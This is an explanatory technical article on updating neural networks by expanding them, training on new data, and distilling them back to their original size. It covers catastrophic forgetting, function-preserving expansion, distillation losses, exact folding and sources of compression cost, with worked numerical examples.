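# Expanding a neural network to learn new data and distilling it back to its original size

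## Why updating a trained model is hard, and what expanding and distilling it is meant to solve

Expanding and distilling is a way to update a trained neural network. Engineers add parameters to the network, train the enlarged version on new data, and then train a network of the original size to imitate the enlarged one. The model people use therefore stays the same size after every update. The method belongs to continual learning, the part of machine learning concerned with training data that arrive in instalments. Its weak point is the last step, because the smaller network may fail to reproduce everything the larger one could do.

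Apple's AFM 3 Core, a language model presented in June 2026 that runs on phones, has 3 billion parameters. Apple says traditional language models need all of their weights in the device's active memory, which limits how large they can be on consumer hardware. A second Apple model keeps 20 billion parameters in flash storage and activates 1 to 4 billion at a time, but it needs the company's most capable chips. A developer might want to add a language, or a year's worth of news, to a 3-billion-parameter phone model while still supporting the phones that customers already own. The developer could not switch to a larger model, because it would not fit on those phones.

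The straightforward way to update a model is to train a new one of the same size from scratch on the old and new data together. This takes a lot of computing. For *SmolLM3* (2025), the company Hugging Face trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 11.2 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), using 384 of Nvidia's H100 processors for 24 days. That is about 221,000 processor-hours, not counting the later stages in which the model learned to handle long documents and follow instructions. A developer may do this once but is unlikely to repeat it for every update. *Beyond Static Models* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) calls full retraining impractical where knowledge needs frequent updates.

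Sometimes a developer cannot retrain a model on all the data, whatever the budget. *Continual Learning for Robotics* (Lesort, Lomonaco and colleagues, 2019) lists cases in which the developer has thrown away the original training data or no longer has the right to use them. Medical records are one example, and the right to erasure in European data protection law can have the same effect. The paper also mentions embedded platforms, such as the computer inside a robot, which lack the power to retrain on everything.

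### Fine-tuning and forgetting

A neural network's parameters are the numbers it learns during training. Most are weights, which multiply signals as they pass from one layer to the next, and the rest are mainly biases, which are added to those signals. During training, a program feeds the network examples, computes an error score called the loss, and shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Fine-tuning applies the same procedure to an already trained model, using new data and usually far less of it. *Forgetting in Language Models* (Marek, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes fine-tuning as the common way to improve a language model's specific capabilities, because training from scratch has become so expensive.

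When a trained network is updated on new data alone, the loss measures only its errors on that data. *Class-Incremental Learning* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an image classifier that first learns birds and dogs, then tigers and fish, then monkeys and sheep. While the classifier trains only on tigers and fish, the loss does not penalise it for failing to recognise birds. The classifier uses the same weights for all the animals, so training will change a weight to improve its answers on tigers even if the change makes its answers on birds worse. The sharp loss of earlier abilities when a network trains only on new data is called catastrophic forgetting. *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues, 2016) explains that it happens because training for task B changes weights that mattered for task A.

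They add that forgetting does not occur when training mixes data from all tasks, since the weights then have to suit every task at once. But that requires keeping the old data. A common compromise is a replay memory, a stored sample of old training data that the developer mixes into later training. Zhou and colleagues use a memory of fixed total size, divided equally among all classes seen so far, so each old class keeps fewer examples as updates add new classes. A memory of 2,000 images holds 200 of each class when there are ten classes, and 20 of each when there are a hundred.

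Another remedy is to restrict how far the weights may move. Kirkpatrick and colleagues point out that penalizing changes to all weights equally protects the old task but leaves too little freedom to learn the new one properly. Their method, elastic weight consolidation, estimates how much each weight matters to the old task and restricts changes to the important ones more. Researchers call the general conflict between keeping what a model has learned (stability) and learning something new (plasticity) the stability-plasticity dilemma.

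Researchers disagree about how much learning new data conflicts with retaining old data. Marek and colleagues argue that the conflict is not inherent. They think a network with enough capacity, or room in its parameters to store information, should be able to learn new data without changing its predictions on old data, provided that the training objective includes some signal about the old data. They attribute forgetting to the lack of such a signal, too little capacity, or the way training proceeds, particularly large changes to the parameters in a single step. Replay alone may not be enough for a phone model with little spare capacity. More parameters would help, but the larger model would not fit on the phone.

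### Growing the network and shrinking it again

*Progressive Neural Networks* (Rusu, Rabinowitz and colleagues, 2016) describes an early and extreme form of growth, which adds a complete new network, called a column, for every new task. The older columns are frozen, and the new column receives their internal features through sideways connections. The network cannot forget an old task because nothing it used for that task ever changes.

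However, the network grows with every task. Each new column connects to all earlier ones, so ten tasks need 45 sets of sideways connections and twenty tasks need 190. Engineers still build on the design, and *LLM-Guided Compositional Continual Learning for Robot Manipulation with Gated Low-Rank Experts* (2026) also objects that the number of sideways parameters in the original form rises with the square of the number of tasks. Someone also has to specify the task so that the network can use the right column. Rusu and colleagues saw that the new columns used only a fraction of their added capacity and suggested that later work might prune the network or compress it during learning.

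Knowledge distillation already existed as a way to compress networks. It trains one network, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) developed it in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, building on earlier work by Rich Caruana and collaborators. A large model or a group of models may be the best way to extract structure from data, but a service with many users needs something small and fast. They proposed thinking of a network's knowledge as its mapping from inputs to outputs, which a network of another shape can learn, rather than as particular parameter values.

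The student learns from the probabilities the teacher assigns to every class, including the wrong ones. These probabilities show which classes resemble each other, while an ordinary label gives only the correct class. In Hinton and colleagues' example, a model is very unlikely to mistake a picture of a BMW for a garbage truck, but that mistake is still far more likely than mistaking it for a carrot.

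Distillation still needs inputs on which to compare the two networks. If the developer has only new images, the student can learn how the teacher handles those but little about how it handles the old ones. One reason Rusu and colleagues gave for not relying on distillation is that it assumes a lasting store of data for all tasks, which may not exist.

Each update round is one expand-then-distill cycle, which starts from the model currently in use. The developer adds parameters and trains the enlarged network on the new data, usually together with a replay memory. The resulting expanded model then serves as the teacher for a student of the original size, the compressed model. The added parameters are meant to hold what the network learns from the new data, so that training does not have to overwrite the weights on which the old abilities depend. If this works, the expanded model can give the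 student the right outputs for both old and new inputs. The compressed model then goes into use, the developer discards the extra parameters, and the next round starts from the compressed model.

Combining expansion with distillation dates from 2018, when *Progress & Compress* (Schwarz, Luketina and colleagues) proposed learning each task in a separate column and distilling that column into a second network of fixed size. A later method, "regularize, expand, and compress", enlarges the network itself and distils it back to its original architecture (described in *A Multi-Agent Adaptive Deep Learning Framework for Online Intrusion Detection*, 2023). The approach spans two families in the usual classification of the field. *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) places methods that add capacity in one family and methods that distil an earlier model's behaviour into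 the current one in another.

That last use of distillation is meant to prevent forgetting, not to shrink the network, though it is easily confused with compression. *iCaRL* (Rebuffi, Kolesnikov and colleagues, 2016) records the network's outputs for the old classes before an update, then trains the same network to keep producing them while it learns the new classes. The teacher and student are therefore essentially the same size.

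### Test settings and standard measures

Much of the evidence comes from class-incremental learning, a test setting that Rebuffi and colleagues named. New classes arrive in batches, and after each batch the model must distinguish among all the classes it has seen, without being told which batch an image belongs to. Rebuffi and colleagues also required that memory and computation stay bounded, or grow only very slowly, as classes accumulate. Otherwise one could store every image and retrain. Task-incremental learning is easier because the model is told which batch an image comes from and only has to choose among the classes in that batch.

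Two measures are standard. Let $A_t$ be the model's accuracy after round $t$ on test images from all classes seen up to then. After $T$ rounds, the last accuracy is $A_T$, and the average incremental accuracy is

$$\bar{A} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} A_t .$$

Last accuracy and average accuracy are both still used, for instance in *Dual-Mode Low-Rank Learner with Bridge-Prototype Ensemble for Vision-Language Class-Incremental Learning* (2026), and they can differ considerably for the same model. If accuracy is 90, 80, 74, 70 and 66% over five rounds, the last accuracy is 66% and the average is 76%. The average includes the first round, before any forgetting could occur, so the last accuracy is a better measure of the model's state after many updates.

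Neither number separates a failure to keep old classes from a failure to learn new ones. To separate them, researchers compute forgetting, which *Two-Way Is Better Than One* (2026) defines as the best accuracy the model ever had on a batch of classes minus its final accuracy on that batch, averaged over batches. The counterpart of forgetting is intransigence, the inability to learn a new task. An earlier survey, *Class-incremental learning* (2020), warns that these measures are less useful in the class-incremental setting than in the task-incremental one, for which researchers designed them. One reason is that a model choosing among a hundred classes has more ways to misclassify a bird than one choosing among ten, so its accuracy on birds may fall even if it has forgotten nothing.

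A drop in accuracy can also mislead because accuracy at a single moment cannot distinguish knowledge the network has lost from knowledge it still holds but fails to produce. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) describes language models that stop recalling old facts during fine-tuning and later recall some of them again, although the training data never repeat those facts. The recovered facts must have remained in the network while it failed to produce them.

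### Compression cost and accumulated compression cost

Each round of an expand-then-distill cycle produces an expanded model and a compressed model, and comparing the two isolates the effect of compression. If $m(E_t)$ and $m(C_t)$ are the scores of the expanded and compressed models in round $t$, on any measure where higher is better, the compression gap is $m(E_t) - m(C_t)$. The gap can be negative, since a student sometimes does better than its teacher.

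The following figures are invented, but they show why compression cost and forgetting differ.

| | Accuracy on old classes | Accuracy on new classes |
|---|---|---|
| Model in use before the update | 80% | – |
| Expanded model | 74% | 85% |
| Compressed model | 71% | 81% |

This model's accuracy on the old classes falls by 9 percentage points over the whole update. Six of those points were lost before compression began, perhaps because the replay memory was too small or because the test now includes more classes. Compression caused the other 3. On the new classes, compression lowers accuracy by 4 points, and there is no forgetting because no previously deployed model could recognise those classes. A study that reports results only from before and after the whole update cannot separate the losses caused by compression from those that came earlier.

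The 3 points could come from training the student too briefly or on too few old images, so they do not prove that the smaller network lacks capacity, either. Training a network of the original size on all the old and new data at once would help test this. If it reaches 78% on the old classes, a network of that size can do better than 71%, and the problem is elsewhere in the procedure. If it also stops at about 71%, limited capacity becomes the more likely explanation.

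A further loss, the accumulated compression cost, can build up over several rounds because each round starts from a model that has already been compressed. Suppose the student in round 4 fails to learn the teacher's distinction between two breeds of dog. The expanded model in round 5 grows out of that student and may also lack the distinction. If so, the expanded and compressed models of round 5 fail on the same images, and the compression cost measured for that round doesn't include the loss. But the replay memory may contain enough pictures of the two breeds for training in round 5 to restore the distinction. Adding up the costs of the separate rounds can therefore underestimate or overestimate the accumulated cost.

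A better estimate needs a second run through the same data in which the developer never compresses the model, so each round starts from the previous expanded model. The performance lost to repeated compression is then roughly the gap between the two runs' expanded models in the final round. This estimate is rough because the uncompressed network grows every round, and part of its lead comes from its size. The second run can also forget if its older parameters keep changing or its replay memory holds too few old examples. Old abilities lost in both runs count towards total forgetting but not towards the loss from compression, because they leave no gap between the runs.

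## How one cycle works, step by step

Methods differ in the details, but an expand-then-distill cycle generally has six steps.

1. Copy the model in use.
2. Add parameters to the copy, ideally in a way that leaves its outputs unchanged at first.
3. Choose which parameters to freeze, meaning to hold fixed, and which to train.
4. Train the enlarged copy on the new data, together with the replay memory if there is one. This produces the expanded model.
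5. Train a network of the original size to reproduce the expanded model's outputs. This produces the compressed model.
6. Put the compressed model into use and discard the expanded one.

Ferdinand, Clement and colleagues (2024) follow these steps closely in *Feature Expansion and enhanced Compression for Class Incremental Learning*. Their image classifier has a backbone, which turns an image into a list of numbers called features, and a classification layer, which turns the features into a score for each class. When new classes arrive, they freeze the backbone and add a trainable copy beside it. A larger classification layer takes the features from both as input. They train the new backbone and the classification layer on the new images and the replay memory. Then they distil this larger network into a student with one backbone, which starts from the previous model's weights, and discard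 the larger network.

### Three ways to add parameters

The first way is to widen existing layers. A layer consists of units, each of which computes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes it through an activation function. The most common activation function, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. *LACE* (2026) describes a method that adds one unit at a time, up to a fixed maximum, when the training loss indicates that the network needs more capacity. Each new unit starts with small random weights, which limit but may not eliminate its effect on the existing outputs.

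Making every layer of a network $g$ times as wide multiplies the weights in most layers by $g^2$, because each layer then has more units and each unit has more inputs (Pham, Teterwak and colleagues, *MixtureGrowth*). Doubling the width therefore means about four times as many weights. Widening only part of the network adds fewer parameters. In *Grow, Don't Overwrite*, Adila, Mazzawi and colleagues (2026) work with transformers, the type of network behind most language models, and widen only the inner layer of each feed-forward block, the part of a transformer that processes each token separately. In a model with a billion parameters, this adds about 60% to the original count.

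A second option is to put a new network beside the old one, as Ferdinand and colleagues do with their second backbone. Schwarz and colleagues train a column on the current task, giving it features from a fixed-size network as extra input, and later distil the column into that network. They keep the column for the next task, but recommend resetting its weights if the tasks differ a lot.

The third form, a low-rank update, adds far fewer parameters. It changes a large weight matrix by adding the product of two thin ones. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million weights. Two matrices of 4,096 by 16 and 16 by 4,096 have about 131,000 in total, less than 1% as many, and their product has the same shape as the large matrix. In *Language Models Need Sleep*, Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues (2026) add low-rank modules as "experts", small sub-networks that a component called the router switches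 on only for some inputs.

### Adding units without changing the output

A function-preserving expansion adds parameters without changing the network's output for any input. If the expansion did change the outputs, training would have to repair the damage before the extra parameters could be of any use. *Net2Net* (Chen, Goodfellow and Shlens, 2015) introduced the idea to speed up the training of larger networks.

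The simplest version duplicates every unit in a layer and halves the weights on the connections leaving it. Let $x$ be the input to the layer, $W_1$ the incoming weights, $W_2$ the outgoing weights and $\phi$ the activation function. The units then have the values $h = \phi(xW_1)$, and the output is $hW_2$. After duplication, each copy has the same incoming weights as its original, so it computes the same value, and the layer now holds $h$ twice. The output is

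$$\begin{bmatrix} h & h \end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix} \tfrac12 W_2 \\ \tfrac12 W_2 \end{bmatrix} = \tfrac12 hW_2 + \tfrac12 hW_2 = hW_2 .$$

Suppose two units have values 3 and 1 and outgoing weights 2 and −1. The output is $3 \times 2 + 1 \times (-1) = 5$. The doubled layer has values 3, 1, 3 and 1 and outgoing weights 1, −½, 1 and −½, so its output is still $3 - \tfrac12 + 3 - \tfrac12 = 5$.

The proof holds for any input and any activation function that acts on each unit separately. It also works for $k$ copies if each outgoing weight is divided by $k$. Chen and colleagues use a more flexible version in which some units have more copies than others, and they divide each unit's outgoing weights by its number of copies. Duplicating only the first unit in the example would give values of 3, 1 and 3 and outgoing weights of 1, −1 and 1, so the output would still be 5.

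However, two units with the same incoming and outgoing weights receive the same updates during training, so they stay identical and the second adds no ability. Chen and colleagues therefore add a little noise to every copy except the first, so the enlarged network matches the original only approximately. The noise is unnecessary if the training procedure already treats the copies differently, for instance by switching off units at random. Pham and colleagues, who build each layer's weights by mixing shared templates, had a related problem: copying the mixing coefficients into the enlarged network could harm training.

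Engineers can also make a network deeper without changing its function. They insert a layer whose weight matrix is the identity matrix, which passes each value through unchanged. This works with ReLU because the previous layer's outputs are already zero or positive, so a second ReLU leaves them as they are. It fails with activation functions such as the logistic sigmoid, which would squash the values a second time.

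Starting with a smaller network does not appear to limit the larger network's final accuracy. Chen and colleagues trained an image classifier with about 30% of the usual parameters in most layers, widened it to the standard size, and continued training. The widened network reached the same final accuracy as a standard-size network trained from scratch, and reached it faster. But both stages used the same data, so the experiment did not test whether the network would forget old data while learning new data.

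### What to freeze and what to train

Because a function-preserving expansion leaves the network's outputs unchanged, Chen and colleagues consider it safe to train all the parameters immediately. This suits a network that continues training on the same data. If the data are new, changing the old weights can cause the forgetting that the expansion was supposed to prevent.

Adila and colleagues therefore freeze the original weights and train only the duplicates, in a variant they call G-Freeze. This does not fully preserve the old behaviour, because half of each widened layer's output comes from the copies after duplication, and training can change that half. In a low-rank update, by contrast, one of the two thin matrices usually starts at zero. Their product is then zero, so the frozen weights initially produce the whole output (*BaLoRA*, 2026).

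Adila and colleagues also describe G-Train, which trains both copies of the incoming weights and freezes all the outgoing ones. The copies start with the same incoming and outgoing weights, so they stay identical unless noise or some other randomness separates them. In G-Freeze, the copies diverge at the first update because only one of them can change.

Freezing the first backbone preserves the old features, but adding a second can still change the network's answers for old classes. In *FOSTER* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2022), the score for an old class is the old network's score plus a correction from the new backbone, while the score for a new class comes from the new backbone alone. The new backbone is trained to reduce the old network's errors, an idea from a statistical technique called gradient boosting. The correction can improve answers for the old classes. For example, a network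 trained only on tigers, cats and monkeys may have learned to use stripes but not ears. Once birds and fish are added, ears help distinguish the animals, and the new backbone can add that feature. However, a badly trained correction can make answers for the old classes worse.

Researchers disagree about how much the new backbone should learn about old classes. Ferdinand and colleagues give it an additional training task in which it must tell the new classes apart but treat all the old ones as a single category. They argue that it would otherwise duplicate the frozen backbone's features and overfit the few stored images, learning peculiarities that other images don't share. Wang and colleagues require the new backbone to recognise every class by itself. They worry that if the old network already classifies the stored images correctly, the new backbone would have no error to learn from and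 so would learn nothing about the old classes.

### The distillation loss

Once the expanded model is ready, the student learns from its probabilities. A classifier first computes a score for each class, known as a logit, and then converts the logits $z_i$ into probabilities with the softmax function. Hinton and colleagues divide the logits by a temperature $T$ before the conversion:

$$p_i(T) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}} .$$

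A higher temperature spreads the probability more evenly. Suppose a teacher gives logits of 4, 2 and 0 for cat, dog and car. At temperature 1, their exponentials are 54.60, 7.39 and 1, and dividing each by the sum, 62.99, gives probabilities of 86.7%, 11.7% and 1.6%. At temperature 2, the logits are halved to 2, 1 and 0, the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and dividing by their sum, 11.11, gives 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0%.

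| | Cat | Dog | Car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's logits | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Probability at temperature 1 | 86.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% |
| Probability at temperature 2 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |

The order of the classes stays the same, but the two wrong classes together rise from 13% to 33% of the probability. The student computes its own probabilities $q_i(T)$ at the same temperature, and the loss measures how far they are from the teacher's:

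$$L_{\text{soft}} = T^2 \sum_i p_i(T)\,\log\frac{p_i(T)}{q_i(T)} .$$

The sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities match. Hinton and colleagues use cross-entropy as the loss instead. The two differ only by an amount that does not depend on the student, so training proceeds the same way.

Suppose the student's logits are 4, 1 and 1. It recognises the cat but has not learned that a cat looks more like a dog than like a car. At temperature 1 its loss is about 0.05. At temperature 2 the sum is about 0.04, and multiplying by $T^2 = 4$ gives about 0.15. The higher temperature therefore gives the student's mistake about the wrong classes roughly three times as much weight. The factor $T^2$ compensates for the gradients, which determine the direction each parameter moves in training and shrink in proportion to $1/T^2$ as the temperature rises.

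That factor matters when the developer also has correct labels and wants to combine the two kinds of target. If $y$ is the correct class and $w$ a weight between 0 and 1, the combined loss is

$$L = (1-w)\,L_{\text{soft}} - w\,\log q_y(1) .$$

Hinton and colleagues generally got the best results with a low weight on the labels. A small student usually cannot match the teacher exactly, and they found that erring towards the correct answer helps. After training, the student goes back to temperature 1.

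At very high temperatures, distillation amounts to matching the logits themselves. For a large $T$, $e^{z/T}$ is close to $1 + z/T$. If the teacher's logits $v_i$ and the student's logits $z_i$ each average zero over $N$ classes, the gradient of the unscaled loss for each student logit is then approximately

$$\frac{z_i - v_i}{N T^2} ,$$

which is proportional to the gradient of the squared difference between the logits. Lower temperatures give less weight to classes that the teacher considers very unlikely. That can help a student with little capacity. In Hinton and colleagues' experiments with handwritten digits, students with at least 300 units in each of two hidden layers did about equally well at all temperatures above 8. With only 30 units per layer, temperatures between 2.5 and 4 worked clearly better than higher or lower ones. Wang and colleagues use a temperature of 2 to compress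 their two backbones into one.

### Choices in the compression step

A student that starts with random weights has to learn everything from the teacher. Ferdinand and colleagues instead start the student from the previous model, which already recognises the old classes, so it mainly has to add the new ones. But if most of the images used for distillation show new classes, the student can forget the old ones during compression, just as a model can during ordinary fine-tuning.

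Schwarz and colleagues face this risk in a severe form because they distil using inputs from the new task alone. Their teacher has also learned only the new task, so it cannot remind the student of the old ones. They protect the old tasks with a version of elastic weight consolidation. In simplified form, the loss for task $k$ is

$$L_k = D\big(\text{teacher},\ \text{student}\big) + \frac{\gamma}{2}\sum_j F_j\,\big(\theta_j - \theta_j^{\text{old}}\big)^2 ,$$

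where $D$ is the divergence between the two sets of outputs, $\theta_j$ is a weight of the student, $\theta_j^{\text{old}}$ is its value before the update, and $F_j$ estimates how important it was to earlier tasks. The constant $\gamma$ is below 1, so the protection of older tasks fades as new ones arrive. Schwarz and colleagues intend this, because a network of fixed size eventually has to make room.

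The developer also has to choose whether the student should match only the teacher's outputs or also its internal features. Outputs are easier to compare because both networks score the same classes. But an expanded model with two backbones has twice as many features as a student with one, so the developer needs a way to translate between them. The evidence for matching features is mixed. Chen and colleagues trained a larger network to predict the internal values of a smaller one and found no significant advantage. In *ExpandNets*, Guo, Alvarez and Salzmann (2020) found that a compact image classifier learned better from a larger teacher by matching its outputs than by either of two methods based on internal features.

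*Representation Compensation Networks for Continual Semantic Segmentation* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) matches internal features between teacher and student networks that label every pixel of an image. The teacher is the model from the previous round, so the aim is to prevent forgetting, not to shrink the network. The method compares averages over small regions of the image instead of individual values, to keep the teacher's isolated errors from spreading to the student.

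### Which inputs the teacher answers

Old classes are badly underrepresented in the new data and the replay memory, the obvious inputs for distillation. Wang and colleagues run one test on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs with 100 classes and 500 training images per class. Ten classes arrive per round, and the memory holds 2,000 images. The sixth round therefore has 5,000 images of ten new classes but only 2,000 images of fifty old ones, or 40 per class. Researchers counter the imbalance by giving rarer classes more weight in the distillation loss or, as Ferdinand and colleagues do, by pasting patches of stored old images into new ones.

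The teacher assigns a probability to every class, so its outputs on images of some classes can carry information about others. Hinton and colleagues removed all images of the digit 3 from the data used for distillation, and the student still recognised 877 of the 1,010 threes in the test set. Most of its errors came from a single parameter, the bias of the class "3", which was much too low. After they raised it, the student missed only 14 threes. When they distilled using only sevens and eights, the student got 47.3% of all test digits wrong, which fell to 13.2% after a similar bias adjustment. But digits share many strokes, and a teacher's outputs on photographs of trucks may reveal much less about how it recognises birds.

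Distillation does not need labels, so the developer can also use unlabelled data. Wang and colleagues suggest downloading images from a similar domain, distilling on them, and then deleting them to save storage, but they did not use such images in their experiments. Choosing data is harder for large general-purpose models. *Continual Distillation of Teachers from Different Domains* (2026) notes that these models' original training data are typically unavailable, undisclosed or too large to reuse, and that a substitute may come from a domain the teacher was not trained on. The teacher's outputs could then be a poor guide for the student.

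A language model can generate its own inputs. Behrouz and colleagues use two kinds of text, one written by the teacher and one by the student. Using the student's text is known as on-policy distillation: the student writes, and the teacher's probabilities show at each token what the teacher would have been likely to write there. If $D(y)$ is the divergence between the two models' probabilities over a text $y$, the loss is

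$$L = (1-\lambda)\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \text{teacher}}\big[D(y)\big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \text{student}}\big[D(y)\big] ,$$

where $\lambda$ sets the share of student-written text and $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average. The student's own text matters because, once in use, the student will have to continue from what it has written, including its mistakes. Behrouz and colleagues found that the student could take in the teacher's knowledge this way and still imitate its behaviour only weakly. They added a second stage, in which the student completes passages written by the teacher and earns a reward for staying close to the original.

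This procedure transfers knowledge in the opposite direction from ordinary compression. The model has fast blocks, which update often, and slow blocks, which update rarely. Before a fast block changes, the procedure adds a low-rank expert to the next slower block, freezes everything else, and trains the expert to preserve what the model could do before the change. It then resets the experts in the fast block to free capacity for new material. The slower block keeps its added expert, so the model does not return to its original size after each round.

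### When the added parameters fold back exactly

Some expansions need no distillation, because algebra turns the trained large network into a small one with the same outputs, up to rounding error. Guo and colleagues replace each linear layer of a compact network with several linear layers in a row, with no activation functions between them. Applying the matrix $W_1$ and then $W_2$ is the same as applying the single matrix $W_2W_1$, so after training they multiply each series of matrices together and recover a network of the original shape.

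Suppose the original layer has two inputs and one output, and so two weights. The expansion puts three units in between:

$$W_1 = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad W_2 = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & 2 & 1 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad W_2W_1 = \begin{bmatrix} 2 & 1 \end{bmatrix}.$$

The nine weights fold into two. For the input (0, 1), the three units have the values 0, 1 and −1, and the output is $0 + 2 - 1 = 1$. The folded layer also gives $0 \times 2 + 1 \times 1 = 1$.

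This no longer works if the three units have a ReLU. The −1 becomes 0, so the output for (0, 1) is now 2. The output for (1, 0) is also 2, and the output for (1, 1) is 3. With two weights and no activation function, the output for (1, 1) would have to be the sum of the other two, which is 4. A student with only those two weights can therefore at best approximate the expanded layer.

The same principle applies to convolutions, the layers that slide a small filter across an image. Guo and colleagues expanded one small classifier from about 150,000 parameters to about 653,000 during training. After folding, it classified small photographs into ten classes with 80.3% accuracy, against 78.6% for the same network trained without expansion. As *DO-Conv* (2020) points out for a similar method, the extra linear layers do not let the network express anything new, so the gain must come from easier training.

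Low-rank updates can be merged into the original matrix for a similar reason. If $W$ is the frozen matrix and $B$ and $A$ are the thin ones, the output is $Wx + BAx = (W + BA)x$, so the developer can store $W + BA$ in place of $W$. *Scaling Sparse Fine-Tuning to Large Language Models* (2024) attributes this to the update running in parallel with the original matrix and containing no nonlinear function. The experts in Behrouz and colleagues' model cannot be merged this way because the router activates different experts for different inputs, and a single fixed matrix cannot switch between them.

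Zhang and colleagues use exact folding for repeated updates. During training, each convolution in their network has two parallel branches, one frozen and one trainable, whose outputs are combined before the activation function. Each branch also includes a normalisation step, which in use subtracts a fixed mean $\mu_i$, divides by a fixed spread $\sigma_i$, multiplies by $\gamma_i$ and adds a constant. All of these operations are linear apart from the constants, so for a simple sum of the two branches the merged filter is

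$$\hat W = \frac{\gamma_0 W_0}{\sigma_0} + \frac{\gamma_1 W_1}{\sigma_1} ,$$

and the constants merge into a single bias. At the start of the next round they freeze the merged branch and train a new one beside it, which starts from the previous trainable branch. *Branch-Tuning* (2024) describes a related method that adds branches for new data and folds them into the original convolutions, without storing old models or old data.

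*DepthShrinker* (2022) is an intermediate case. It expands convolutions into larger blocks that contain activation functions, trains the network, and then removes those functions so the blocks can merge. Removing an activation function changes what the network computes, so the method relies on removing functions that matter little to the final accuracy.

Duplicated units can be folded back exactly while the copies are still identical, but generally not after training has made them different. Two backbones with activation functions can't be folded into one either, so both cases call for distillation.

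If an expansion can be folded exactly into the original network, the compressed model gives the same answers as the expanded one, apart from rounding, so compression itself loses no performance. The network can still forget, because the merged weights differ from the old ones, but any forgetting is already present in the expanded model. This kind of expansion also doesn't help if the original network is too small for all the old and new data, because the expanded model can compute only what a network of the original size could.

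## What theory says a network of fixed size can keep

A useful standard for the compressed model is a network of the same size trained on all the old and new data together. Let $R(M)$ be the error of a model $M$ on test data from everything taught so far. If $E$ is the expanded model, $C$ the compressed model and $J$ the jointly trained one, then

$$R(C) - R(J) = \underbrace{R(E) - R(J)}_{\text{excess error of expanded model}} + \underbrace{R(C) - R(E)}_{\text{compression cost}} .$$

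In the earlier invented example, the expanded model has 74% accuracy on the old classes and the compressed model has 71%. If joint training reaches 78%, the compressed model has 7 points of excess error. The expanded model already had 4 of those points, and compression added the other 3. The expanded model's excess error can be negative, because it has more parameters than the jointly trained network. If the expanded model reached 81% and compression again lowered accuracy by 3 points, the compressed model would match joint training at 78%.

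### Three sources of compression cost

A student can fall short of the expanded model because it is too small, because the distillation inputs miss some of the old knowledge, or because training does not find the best weights. To separate these causes, let $C_{\text{all}}$ be the network of the original size that best matches the expanded model on all relevant inputs, old and new. Let $C_{\text{avail}}$ be the one that best matches it on the inputs the developer actually has. Then

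$$R(C) - R(E) = \underbrace{R(C_{\text{all}}) - R(E)}_{\text{capacity}} + \underbrace{R(C_{\text{avail}}) - R(C_{\text{all}})}_{\text{inputs}} + \underbrace{R(C) - R(C_{\text{avail}})}_{\text{optimisation}} .$$

This adapts a standard way of dividing a model's error. *Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning* (2016) and *A Survey on Large-scale Machine Learning* (2020) both divide it into approximation error (no model of the chosen kind fits perfectly), estimation error (the training sample is finite) and optimisation error (training stops short of the best fit). In distillation, the inputs can be unrepresentative as well as few, since most of them may come from the new data.

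The small ReLU layer from the folding example illustrates all three causes. It outputs 2, 2 and 3 for the inputs (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The student has two weights and no activation function. Here the layer's outputs count as correct, and the error is the sum of squared differences from them.

| | Output for (1, 0) | Output for (0, 1) | Output for (1, 1) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expanded layer | 2 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
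| Best student given all three inputs | 1.67 | 1.67 | 3.33 | 0.33 |
| Best student without (1, 1) | 2 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Same student, stopped halfway from zero weights | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Limited capacity accounts for an error of 0.33, the lowest that any pair of weights can reach across all three inputs. Leaving (1, 1) out of training adds 0.67. The student then matches the expanded layer exactly on the two inputs it trains on, so its training loss doesn't reflect the added error. Stopping training halfway adds another 2.

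A thought experiment can isolate each cause in a real network by removing the other two. To isolate capacity, we can imagine that the developer has kept all the old data and has a training procedure that always finds the best weights. Any remaining gap exists because the smaller network cannot compute what the expanded one does. To isolate the inputs, we can keep the perfect procedure and make the student as large as the expanded model, but train it only on new images. The student could copy the expanded model on every input, but it may still end up with weights that reproduce the expanded model's outputs for tigers and not for birds.

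To test whether optimisation is at fault, a developer who still has all the data could duplicate the units of the model in use and, without further training, use the data to distil the enlarged model into a student of the original size that starts from random weights. The model in use would itself be a perfect student, so any gap between the trained student and the enlarged model means that training failed to find a solution that exists.

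Researchers cannot observe $C_{\text{all}}$ directly, so they usually use joint training as a proxy. *The geometry of forgetting and plasticity in continual learning* (2026) argues that researchers should confirm joint training works at a given size before blaming sequential learning for poor results. But a poor result from joint training does not prove that the network is too small, because training may have failed to find good weights. Guo and colleagues' compact classifier became more accurate with foldable linear layers, so its accuracy without them was not the limit of its capacity.

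*What Makes a Strong Model?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) derives a related split for linear models. It divides the student's error into a mismatch between the features the two models use, noise passed on by the teacher, and the student's own optimisation error. It also shows that a strong teacher can help a student learn fine patterns that the student could not have separated from noise in the raw data. A compressed model might therefore do better than a jointly trained network of the same size. A student can also outperform a teacher of equal or lower capacity by filtering out some of the teacher's noise.

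*On the Generalization of Knowledge Distillation* (2026) limits the student's rank, the number of independent directions it can use. In its linear example, the bound on the student's error is lower when the student's rank is higher, the teacher is more accurate, or the student's inputs are distributed more like the teacher's. These results support treating the loss from limited capacity separately from the loss due to the inputs, but they do not predict how large either will be in a deep network.

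### How many bits a parameter can store

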